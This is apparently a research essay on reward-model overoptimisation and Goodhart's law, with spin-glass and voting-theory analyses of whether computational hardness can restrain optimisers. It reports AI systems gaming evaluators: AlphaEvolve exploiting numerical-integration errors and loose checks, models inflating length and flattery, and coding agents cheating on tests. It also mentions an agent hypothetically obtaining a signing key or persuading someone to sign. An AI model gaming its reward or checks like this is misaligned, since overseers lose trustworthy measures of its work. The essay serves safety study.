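In the mode that the researchers used most, each program searches for a solution rather than containing one, usually by trying to improve the best found so far. A single call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of evaluations that each take little compute. The system is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

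The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In 11 dimensions, for example, it fit 593 equal spheres around a central one, where the previous record was 592.

AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the evaluators, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some evaluators tested a condition, such as a function never being negative, only at a limited number of points. Others relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. Terence Tao, a mathematician on the project, gives another example in his blog post *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted polygons in which each corner is equally far from four other corners, but the evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately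 equal, so a shape could score highly without having the required property.

The most informative case is the first problem the team tried, in which AlphaEvolve had to propose a function that makes a certain ratio as large as possible. Mathematicians knew a function that achieves about 0.37 and had proved that no function can exceed 0.411. The evaluator calculated the necessary areas by numerical integration, an approximation that can be badly wrong for very irregular functions. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed an irregular function that exploited this error and received an impossibly high score. It made poor progress on the real problem, which Georgiev and colleagues blame partly on how they had set up the search.

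The search was therefore able to exploit the evaluator's error even though it was too weak to solve the problem. The proven limit of 0.411 made the error easy to recognise. Most reward models have no known upper limit on what a good reply can score, so a false high score may look like a success.

### Combinations or single features?

These cases show that approximate search can exploit a proxy. They are weaker evidence that it finds misspecified interaction terms, because many known cases involve a single feature.

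Wang and colleagues group excessive length, flattery and formatting as "feature-level" exploitation, which they call the most common form. In other experiments with a similar setup, Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. A proxy that rewards every extra word is wrong only about length, because extra words eventually stop improving the answer.

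*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length does not fully explain the problem. The remaining errors could involve other single features or combinations of features, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

The legal proxy had no interaction terms, and its main fault was omitting whether the reply gave a correct answer. Length caused much of the harm only because replies had a fixed limit. With more room, a long reply could also have included an answer. Such a limit forces a trade-off between features even when neither affects the value of the other.

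Coding tests are harder to classify because the classification depends on which features one starts with. Let P = 1 if a program passes its tests, and let F = 1 if the tests are a fair check of that program. The proxy is P, but the true utility is closer to PF, because passing means little if the tests are not a fair check. With these features, the proxy omits an interaction. If one instead treats "solves the user's problem" as a basic feature, the proxy omits only that feature.

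AlphaEvolve's irregular functions look more like a real case of interaction. The error arises from how a function's values at many points combine with the evaluator's method of calculation, and no single value causes it alone. But the error is in a numerical method, not in a weight that someone estimated from human preferences.

Li and colleagues' experiments with correctness and brevity remain better evidence about interaction terms. Single-feature errors are also easier to exploit, because every small increase in the feature raises the score. Fast exploitation of length or citations therefore doesn't show that training would find an error that requires six unusual features at once.

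### Stronger models and better rewards

Exploitation does not always increase as models improve. In the benchmark results above, the two models that completed the most tasks had exploit rates of zero. A more capable model can complete more tasks without cheating, and its developer may also have trained it not to cheat. However, a model that does not cheat in, say, 500 independent attempts could still have a true exploit rate as high as about 0.6%. The attempts to cheat in *Coding or Cheating?* also suggest that a model that rarely cheats on tasks it can solve may cheat more often on tasks it can't.

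Gao and colleagues optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both models. This is limited evidence that more capable models need not exploit a proxy more, because the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

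Better proxies have a clearer benefit. In the same study, reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence; it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

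Developers can also retrain the proxy on new replies during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing a total distance d into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the illustrative values for reinforcement learning, four stages would raise the gain at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. The paper does not test this prediction, which cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages.

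A small repair to the reward may not be enough. Sahoo and Shenk considered adding a correct-answer bonus to their legal proxy. A reply containing only the right answer scores about −1.1 on the original proxy, while the average reply late in training scored about 1.0. The bonus would have to exceed about 2 before a short, correct reply could score as high as a long one that gives no answer. They suggest asking for the answer first and rewarding length only up to what fits within the limit.

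Stricter rules removed some of the loopholes available to AlphaEvolve. On several problems related to the one with the irregular functions, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only functions made of a fixed number of equal-width steps, and AlphaEvolve then improved on the published results. For the sphere problem, the evaluator added up how far the spheres overlapped. Rounding errors often kept this total slightly above zero, so the researchers accepted an arrangement only if the total was below about 10⁻²⁰. They could then use a mathematical result to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Such proofs are often possible in mathematics, but developers have no comparable way to confirm that a reply with a high reward-model score is good for the user.

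## How much of an objective's error efficient search can collect

Experiments on particular proxies show that search can exploit errors, but not how much of a proxy's total error a fast search could collect. Models with random errors help answer this, because mathematicians know roughly what the maximum score is in these models and how close fast algorithms come to it.

### Random errors in pairs of features

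Suppose that n yes/no features describe an outcome, and write σᵢ = +1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is absent. Suppose also, for now, that the proxy consists entirely of error:

score(σ) = sum of Aᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ over all pairs i < j

Each weight Aᵢⱼ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. A pair of features adds its weight to the score if both are present or both are absent, and subtracts it otherwise. This is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, introduced in 1975 to describe disordered magnets called spin glasses.

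With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so the score of an outcome picked at random has a standard deviation of about 22. The physicist Giorgio Parisi proposed a formula for the highest score in 1979, and Michel Talagrand later proved it. It gives about 0.763 per feature when there are many features. That would be 763 for 1,000 features, though the average maximum at that size is slightly lower.

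| Way of choosing the outcome | Score from errors alone |
|---|---|
| At random | 0, give or take 22 |
| Best of a million random outcomes | 109 |
| One greedy pass | 530 |
| Spectral method | 637 |
| Best possible | 763 |

The best of m random draws averages at most √(2 log m) standard deviations. For a million draws, this limit is 118, and the actual average is about 109. Random sampling would need about 10⁶⁵ draws to reach half of the maximum.

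The greedy pass sets the features one at a time, choosing for each the value that makes the sum of its interactions with earlier features positive. For feature k, that sum has variance (k − 1)/n before the choice, so the average gain is √(2/π) × √((k − 1)/n). Across all features, the gains average about 0.53 per feature. The pass uses each weight once, so it takes about as much arithmetic as scoring a single outcome, yet it collects 70% of the maximum error any search could collect.

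The spectral method first lets the features take any real values whose squares add up to n. Standard linear algebra finds the best such values quickly, and the method then keeps only their signs. *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2019) reports that this reaches 2/π, or about 0.637, per feature.

### Getting close to the maximum

In the worst case, maximising a function of this kind is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a score within some power of log n of the best. With random weights, Montanari found an algorithm that gets within any fixed percentage of the maximum, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. It works as follows:

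1. Every feature starts out undecided, with a value near 0 on a scale from −1 to +1.
2. The algorithm multiplies the table of weights by the latest round of changes. For each feature, this gives the combined pull of the other features' changes.
3. It subtracts a correction for the feature's own earlier changes, which influenced the other features and would otherwise come back as an echo.
4. It moves each feature a little in the direction of the corrected pull. A rule derived from Parisi's formula sets the size of the move, which depends on the pulls the feature has already received.
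5. After many rounds, it rounds every value to −1 or +1.

Each round takes about n² operations, and the number of rounds depends on the accuracy required but not on n, so the algorithm needs C(ε) × n² operations to get within a fraction ε of the maximum. The rule for the moves is the same for every set of random weights, so it has to be worked out only once. The method also works for many non-normal distributions of the weights.

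Montanari's proof relied on an unproven assumption about overlaps. The overlap of two outcomes is the number of features on which they agree minus the number on which they differ, divided by n. It equals 1 for identical outcomes and is near 0 for unrelated ones. The assumption is that when outcomes are drawn with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is small, the overlaps between pairs of them fill an interval starting at 0, without gaps. A KL penalty of strength T would favour these probabilities if the original model chose all outcomes equally often.

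*Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026) proves that there are no gaps at any T below 1. If there were a gap between overlaps a and b, known conditions would require a certain function to equal a at a and b at b, so its average slope across the gap would be 1. They would also require its slope at each end to be at most 1. Lopatto shows that the slope can only fall and then rise across a gap, so it would stay below 1 in between and could not average 1.

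Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, extends this to the maximum. For every overlap from 0 up to but not including 1, some pairs of near-best outcomes have almost exactly that overlap. A search can therefore approach the top gradually, without jumping between isolated groups of good outcomes. Chen credits the proof arguments to ChatGPT 5.6, and a computer check of the main theorems assumes seven ingredients.

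The original guarantee gave no bound on C(ε). A later analysis of Montanari's version gave a bound that grows like exp(c/ε⁴) for a constant c, so for a permitted error of 10% the exponent is 10,000c. In *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*, Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (November 2026) presented a version that needs only about n²/ε operations. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of operations and somewhat more than quadruples the number of features for which the guarantee holds.

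The guarantee contains an unspecified constant, so it does not establish anything about n = 1,000. The operation count also excludes the operations needed to work out Parisi's formula. Herman and colleagues still treat the absence of gaps as a hypothesis rather than relying on the recent proofs.

Stojnic (2025), in *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ~0.76 SK-model ground state free energy*, used a simpler algorithm to reach about 0.76 per feature with only a few thousand features. He concludes that getting near the maximum is typically easy in practice. Finding the exact maximum may still be hard, but an optimiser that stops 1% short has collected almost all of the error.

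### Errors in larger groups of features

Random errors are harder to collect when each one depends on more features. Suppose each error term depends jointly on p features, scaled so that a random outcome still varies by about 22. By the same calculation as for pairs, a greedy pass then gains about 2√(p/π)/(p + 1) per feature. With 1,000 features, that is a total gain of about 450 for groups of four and 320 for groups of ten. The maximum, however, stays between about 763 and 833 for any even p above 2.

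The greedy pass is only one algorithm, but the overlap gap property is a more general obstacle. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) defines it with a score threshold and a range of forbidden overlaps. Two outcomes that both score above the threshold never have an overlap inside that range, so they are either very similar or very different. The same holds when the two outcomes are scored under different but related sets of weights.

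Such a gap defeats any algorithm whose output changes only slightly when the weights change slightly:

1. Suppose that an algorithm of this kind always scores above the threshold.
2. Run it on one set of random weights, then gradually replace those weights with a fresh set and rerun it at each stage.
3. The first output has an overlap of 1 with itself. The last output comes from unrelated weights, so its overlap with the first is near 0.
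4. Since the output changes in small steps, its overlap with the first output must pass through the forbidden range. No pair of high-scoring outcomes can have such an overlap, so the algorithm must have scored below the threshold at some stage.

Many methods are stable in this way. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) lists message-passing algorithms like Montanari's, gradient descent with added noise, shallow circuits of logical operations, and algorithms that compute their output with low-degree polynomials. Some quantum algorithms face the same barrier. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) cites evidence that low-degree polynomials might do as well as any polynomial-time method on random problems of this kind. But nobody has proved that every fast algorithm fails. The main reason to expect this is that nobody has found one that succeeds.

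*Shattering in the Ising Pure p-Spin Model* (2023) describes similar barriers in other random problems, including satisfying random lists of conditions and dividing numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. Such barriers also occur for independent sets in random graphs, where the theory also applies to very large graphs.

The overlap gap property supports the restraint argument better than NP-hardness does, because it concerns typical instances and its proofs do not assume that P ≠ NP. But it only prevents the search from getting very close to the maximum. With groups of four features, the greedy pass still collects four times as much error as the best of a million random draws.

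### Errors without any pattern

At the extreme, every outcome has its own independent error, which physicists call the random energy model. With 1,000 features and the same standard deviation of 22, the highest error is about 833. Scoring one outcome gives no information about any other, so no search can do better than trying outcomes one at a time. A computer that checked a billion outcomes a second for a year would reach at most about 195 on average, less than a quarter of the maximum.

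Intractability would strongly restrain an optimiser if the proxy's errors had no pattern. But such a proxy needs a separate number for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes, and Montanari calls such models somewhat unnatural as optimisation problems because just writing one down takes exponential memory. A reward model has far fewer parameters than there are possible replies, so its errors on different replies have to be related. Cryptographic functions can imitate patternless errors with a short formula, but there is no obvious reason for a model trained on human ratings to do so.

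### What happens to true utility

So far the score has consisted only of error. A real proxy has correct weights as well as errors, and a search collects both. The following calculation is not from a published source, but it uses only standard facts about normal distributions.

Suppose every pair of features has a true weight with variance u²/n and an error with variance e²/n. The weights and errors are all independent and normally distributed with mean zero. For each pair, the optimiser has access only to the sum of the true weight and the error, called the proxy weight.

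1. The proxy weights have variance (u² + e²)/n, so the proxy's maximum is about 0.763n√(u² + e²). A search that reaches a fraction f of the maximum scores f times as much.
2. Given a proxy weight, the expected true weight is u²/(u² + e²) times that weight.
3. The search sees nothing except the proxy weights, so its choice contains no further information about the true ones. The expected true utility of its outcome is therefore the same share, u²/(u² + e²), of the proxy score.
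4. Multiplying the score in step 1 by this share gives

expected true utility = 0.763n × f × u²/√(u² + e²)

The table shows the results for 1,000 features with u = 1.

| Search | True utility, no errors | Errors as large as true weights | Errors twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of a million random outcomes | 109 | 77 | 49 |
| One greedy pass | 530 | 375 | 237 |
| Best possible proxy score | 763 | 540 | 341 |

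True utility rises with better search in every column, even when the errors are twice as large as the true weights. When errors and true weights are equally large, the highest proxy score is 1,079. Only half of that is true utility, but it is still far more than a weaker search would give the user. Chance variation matters little, because true utility has an expected value of 540 and a standard deviation of only about 16.

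The formula can be written in terms of the correlation between proxy and goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang show is 1/√(1 + e²/u²) if goal and error are independent. Maximising a proxy with a correlation of 0.71 therefore gives 71% of the highest possible true utility.

This result fits neither view of intractability well. With pairwise errors, hardness offers little protection, because fast search can collect nearly all of the error. But the outcome is no worse than a weaker search would produce. If computation did limit the optimiser, true utility would fall in the same proportion as the proxy score.

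The proxy's errors here produce the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* says this is apparently the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule. In this model, Bayes' rule would shrink every proxy weight by the same factor, which would correct the inflated forecast of 1,079 but leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged. The outcome with the highest proxy score is therefore already the best choice possible from the proxy alone.

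### When further search does harm

The calculation depends on the errors being independent, centred on zero and equally common in all parts of the proxy. Overoptimisation, such as the falling gold scores in OpenAI's experiments, shows that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

Errors in the same direction can do harm even if each is tiny. Suppose that 300 features are each worth 1, and that every pair of features present together subtracts 0.01. If the proxy leaves out these penalties, an optimiser will include every feature. As features are added, true utility rises to 50.5 at 100 features, returns to zero at 201 and falls to −148.5 at 300.

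Unequal reliability can have a similar effect, as with the boxes of gold coins, where the highest label belonged to an unreliably labelled box.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a geometric cause. A policy can improve its proxy score freely until it reaches the limit of what is possible, and then it has to change direction and move along that limit. Suppose an assistant has room for 12 sentences, x of explanation and y of evidence, and that true utility is x + 2y while the proxy is 2x + y. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two sentences of explanation for each sentence of evidence, which fills the reply at x = 8 and y = 4, with a true utility of 16. After that, the proxy can rise only if explanation replaces evidence, and true utility falls to 12 by the time all 12 sentences are explanation.

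Two wrong weights are enough to cause this decline. With half a million independent errors, lucky and unlucky weights would mostly balance out, so the decline does not appear in the random model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of rare errors also matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model in KL divergence.

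For example, suppose a fraction 1/t³ of replies score above t. A policy could raise the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds at least about 1 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Raising the probability of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in a million can add as much, with a divergence of 0.00003. If the scores followed a normal distribution, raising the average by one standard deviation would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

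Nearly all of this policy's replies are the same as the original model's. If the extreme scores come from errors, average true utility hardly changes, however high the proxy score becomes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although true utility merely fails to improve. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, it grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty. This agrees with the calculation for normal errors.

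Kwa and colleagues also measured two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 replies from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model but raise the average score by less than 0.03. These rewards therefore look light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that their errors are too. The researchers also think real errors are probably not independent of true utility.

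El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how heavy-tailed errors can make a good measure misleading. In one of their models, the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, so the average size of errors above any level grows in proportion to that level. A candidate with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass a high threshold than one with a high goal value, and tends to exceed the threshold by more. Among the top candidates, higher scores therefore go with lower goal values. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value rises, then falls back to its level without selection.

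For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even if measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99. With normal errors and the same correlation, their formula implies that the measure starts to lose its usefulness at about the top one in 50 billion. But if very good outcomes are more common than very large errors, the measure keeps improving as selection becomes stricter.

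The worst case arises when the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which worse outcomes have heavier-tailed errors, and optimisation makes the goal fall without limit. The errors still average zero at every level of the goal, so an ordinary check for bias would not reveal the problem.

They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimated how much its suggestions would change a user's tastes. The designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the real goal. Of 100,000 settings drawn at random, the one that scored highest on the measure had a real value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. One wrong number in the model of the user caused this failure, and random sampling was enough to find the failure.

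*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption that goal and error are independent and classifies outcomes by the value the goal ends up with. In the weak case, the goal's average stays below the best possible value, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The independent normal model counts as "no Goodhart", because the measure and the goal remain positively correlated and the goal keeps rising.

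Maier and colleagues expect harm because a proxy's errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. They add that developers cannot tell in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, and call for a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI. The theorems show that such failures are possible, but not that they are the default. How common they are depends on the errors of actual reward models, and there is little evidence about those errors beyond tests like those of Kwa and colleagues. The difficulty of predicting where harm begins is a stronger reason for caution, since a sample of ordinary replies seldom includes rare extreme errors.

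The structure of the proxy also affects how much harm an extreme error does. In the model with 1,000 features, an extreme error in one pair's weight would determine how those two features relate, but leave the search almost free to choose the rest well. Most of the true utility would remain unless that pair was very harmful. But an extreme error that depends on the whole outcome could determine every feature.

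### Small errors chosen by an adversary

Errors can also cause trouble even when they are all small. Hassidim and Singer (2016), in *Submodular Optimization under Noise*, consider choosing a limited number of features to maximise a submodular utility, where extra features never hurt but add less as the set grows. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection relies on exact values. In their model, the optimiser sees only a proxy, in which an adversary may have changed each set's value by up to a fraction ε, for example 1%.

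They prove that no algorithm can then guarantee much more than about 1/√n of the maximum, even if the number of evaluations it uses grows faster than any polynomial. For 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1%. The proof depends only on the number of evaluations of the proxy, so the result would hold even if P = NP.

The proxy still contains enough information to choose well. An exhaustive search for the permitted set with the highest proxy score would obtain at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) of the best true value, or 98% for errors of 1%. Contrary to the restraint argument, limited search causes the loss, which consists of missed benefits because utilities in this model are never negative.

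A reward model's errors are probably less harmful than errors chosen by an adversary. Hassidim and Singer show that if the error for each set is random and independent of the others, an algorithm can average the values of many similar sets so that the errors nearly cancel. When more than two features are allowed, the algorithm can then come arbitrarily close to the usual 63%. The simple greedy method fails even with these random errors, because it bases each step on one noisy comparison.

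The adversary's errors do little harm when the utility is additive, meaning that it has no interaction terms. An optimiser can score each feature on its own and pick the highest-scoring ones, and a 1% error changes each score by only 1% of that feature's worth. This guarantees the same 98% as exhaustive search, with one evaluation per feature. When features interact, a feature's worth on its own does not determine what it adds to a larger set. If that set is already worth 100, a 1% error in its total can hide the contribution of a feature that adds 1.

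## When computational hardness could serve as a safeguard

Encryption relies on a hard problem to keep messages secret, so hardness can work as a safeguard. To give similar protection against a flawed proxy, it would have to meet four conditions:

1. The problem is hard on the instances that actually arise, not only in the worst case.
2. Harmful outcomes are hard to find, not only the exact optimum.
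3. The problem stays hard as computers get faster and algorithms improve.
4. Good outcomes are easier to find than harmful ones.

Encryption meets these conditions because people designed it to, but nobody designs reward models with them in mind. Encryption keys are random, and a typical key is about as hard to guess as any other. A key with one wrong digit produces gibberish, so getting close does not help an attacker. Designers can use longer keys as computers improve, and the intended reader has the key and never has to solve the hard problem.

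### A test case from voting

In 1989, the voting theorists John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed NP-hardness as a safeguard against dishonest voting. Under any reasonable voting rule with at least three candidates, some voters can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The three suggested that working out how to do so might be too hard. Their idea resembles the restraint argument because a dishonest voter is an optimiser.

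Single transferable voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. Finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard, even for a single voter. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, reports tests on many millions of elections under this rule and one other, using random votes, correlated votes and samples of real voting records. In almost every election, a computer could easily find a manipulation or prove that none existed. Even the worst case is manageable at ordinary sizes, since the known bound for m candidates is about 1.62ᵐ search steps, or roughly 15,500 for 20 candidates.

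Some manipulation requires no search. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability under any reasonable voting rule with three candidates. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) concludes from the wider literature that hardness is an ineffective barrier to manipulation in many settings.

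*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) defends worst-case hardness proofs as a necessary first step, since a problem with a fast general solution cannot be hard on typical instances. It also notes that a method can succeed on most elections without having a fast average running time, because a few very slow cases can dominate the average. But a manipulator does not need a method that works in every election, just as a model can exploit its proxy without succeeding on every instance.

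### Harmful and good outcomes

Computational hardness near the maximum score protects people only if the harm also occurs near that maximum. With random errors in pairs of features, one greedy pass reaches about 70% of the largest possible error. The legal model lost much of its accuracy after barely moving from its starting point.

A limit on search also has to block more harmful behaviour than useful behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes limited optimisation as resting on the intuition that discovering how to hack a reward takes more optimisation than learning the desired behaviour. That was true of the proxy with a barrier, where the harmful step took two changes at once, but not of the training run that rewarded accuracy, format and length, where short, wrong answers were easier to learn than correct ones. According to the paper, a general limit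 on optimisation would probably reduce performance significantly, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, and would probably not be worth the loss.

### More compute and better algorithms

Suppose that the best algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps for n features, where c is a constant. With a budget of C steps, the largest problem it can solve has

n = log₂(C)/c

features. Ten times the compute adds log₂(10)/c, or about 3.3/c, features. The table ignores smaller factors in the running time.

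| c | Features with 10¹⁵ steps | Features with 10¹⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (try every combination) | 50 | 60 |
| 0.26 | 189 | 227 |
| 0.1 | 498 | 598 |

Exponential growth therefore makes extra hardware much less useful, but this protects people only if causing harm requires solving a larger problem than the optimiser can already handle. Suppose c = 1 and the smallest harmful combination requires solving a problem with 100 features. An optimiser with 10¹⁵ steps would need about 10¹⁵ times more compute to find it. If the problem has only 40 features, about 10¹² steps are enough, and the difficulty of solving larger problems does not prevent the harm.

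Better algorithms can matter more than hardware. The best known exact methods for finding the largest independent set take about 1.2ⁿ steps, which corresponds to c = 0.26. Using them instead of trying every combination raises the manageable size from 50 to 189 nodes. Achieving the same increase through hardware alone would take about 10⁴² times more compute. If OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is correct, some algorithms are even faster. With a running time of 2^√n, for example, 10¹⁵ steps would be enough for about 2,480 features, and ten times the compute would add about 340.

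### Objectives made hard on purpose

Developers could also deliberately make an objective hard to maximise. The extreme case is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but can't be reversed by any fast method on more than a negligible share of random inputs. SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits, is widely thought to behave like one. Checking whether a text produces a given string takes a fraction of a second, but finding such a text by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse, because one-way functions have to be hard to reverse on average, not just in the worst case.

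Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 1,000 to the four-feature proxy for any reply whose SHA-256 hash is one particular string. No practical optimiser could find the new maximum, but this would not protect the user, because an optimiser would still optimise the four original features, which are easy to optimise and lead to the confident, flattering reply.

The developer could instead pass the whole objective through a one-way function, so that it has no easy terms. Similar replies would then have unrelated scores, and good replies would be as hard to find as harmful ones, so training could not teach the model anything useful.

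Hardness works better when it guards a specific action. For example, a payment system can require a person's digital signature before transferring money. The person can sign easily, while an AI agent without the secret key has no known practical way to forge the signature. This safeguard meets all four conditions, but only for a danger that the developer has identified. The agent might still find the key on an insecure computer or persuade the person to sign.

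### Why checking is harder than exploiting

Someone checking a proxy has to rule out every outcome that it badly overrates, because an optimiser needs to find only one. With 300 features, there are 4,455,100 possible three-way interactions, and an error in a single one may be enough for an exploit.

Suppose that both the proxy and the true utility were short formulas with pairwise interactions. Anyone who found an outcome with a high proxy score and a low true utility could quickly prove that the proxy was unsafe. But unless NP = coNP, some safe proxies have no short proof that they are safe. Hardness is then a greater obstacle to someone checking the proxy's safety than to the optimiser, because an approximate search is often good enough for the optimiser, but a checker whose approximate search finds no such outcome has not shown that none exists.

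Random tests don't remove this asymmetry. If a checker examines 10,000 random replies and finds no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an optimiser that also draws 10,000 replies has a 95% chance of drawing at least one harmful reply. If the proxy overrates that reply enough, the optimiser will select it.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) makes a similar point about reward models. Developers can collect representative examples of good responses, but describing every way to hack the reward is intractable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* cites a more general theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable. The theorem considers all possible policies, so a proxy might still be safe for a restricted set of them.

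### Quantilisers

Developers can also limit optimisation directly, without relying on any problem being hard. One proposal is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented at a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works:

1. Start with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.
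2. Rank the actions by their expected utility according to the proxy.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the base distribution.

The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base distribution. Choosing only among them multiplies their probabilities by 1/q and reduces all other probabilities to zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so if harm is never negative,

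expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

Suppose one action in 10,000 causes harm of 1,000 and the rest cause none. The base distribution then has an expected harm of 0.1. The last column gives the average proxy score in standard deviations above the base average, assuming that proxy scores are normally distributed.

| q | Greatest chance of harm | Greatest expected harm | Average proxy score |
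|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 100 | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1,000 | 4.0 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.9 standard deviations to the score and allows ten times as much harm. This bound on harm holds whatever errors the proxy contains and however much compute the system has, but it does not apply to a maximiser.

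The guarantee depends on the base distribution being fairly safe, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. The forum post *when to use quantilization* suggests human behaviour as a source. People who write a reward function may overlook some possible failures, but they are unlikely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system makes five decisions in a row, each with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of choices can become 10⁵ times as likely as under the base distribution. This is a problem when the harm comes from the combination of decisions. Choosing the whole sequence at once with q = 0.1 would limit the increase to a factor of 10, but would require ranking whole plans.

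Another way to deal with multi-step plans is to train an agent without rewarding it for distant outcomes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) that combined this training with approval of each step. Language-model agents trained this way avoided multi-step reward hacking, including in a task where the agent wrote both tests and code.

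### Early stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. The rule treats the true reward and the proxy as vectors separated by an angle of at most θ. Training stops once the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below sin(θ) times the size of the proxy vector.

In the example of the assistant with room for 12 sentences, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is 2x + y, where x is the number of sentences of explanation and y is the number of sentences of evidence. The angle θ between them has cosine 4/5, so sin(θ) = 0.6. The proxy vector has length √5, which makes the stopping threshold 0.6 × √5 ≈ 1.34. While the reply still has room, the proxy rises by √5 ≈ 2.24 per unit of movement, which is above the threshold, so training continues. Once the reply is full, replacing evidence with explanation raises the proxy by only 1/√2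 ≈ 0.71 per unit. This is below the threshold, so training stops at x = 8 and y = 4, just before true utility would start to fall from 16.

This caution can forgo further gains in the true utility. A true utility of 2.2x − 0.4y has the same size and the same angle to the proxy. It also equals 16 at the stopping point, but further training would have raised it to 26.4. The rule has to stop because its inputs don't determine which of the two utilities is the real goal.

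The paper's experiments used small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent crosses. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and settings. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If a developer underestimates the angle, the final policy can be as bad as one trained without early stopping.

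*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) presents HedgeTune, a procedure that uses measurements of true reward to decide how strongly to optimise. It can set n for best-of-n sampling, or the selection strength λ in a softer version that chooses among n replies with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). In one test, the researchers made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 replies. Tuning λ then gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws. The method needs a sample of replies with known true rewards, which developers might obtain from a more expensive judge.

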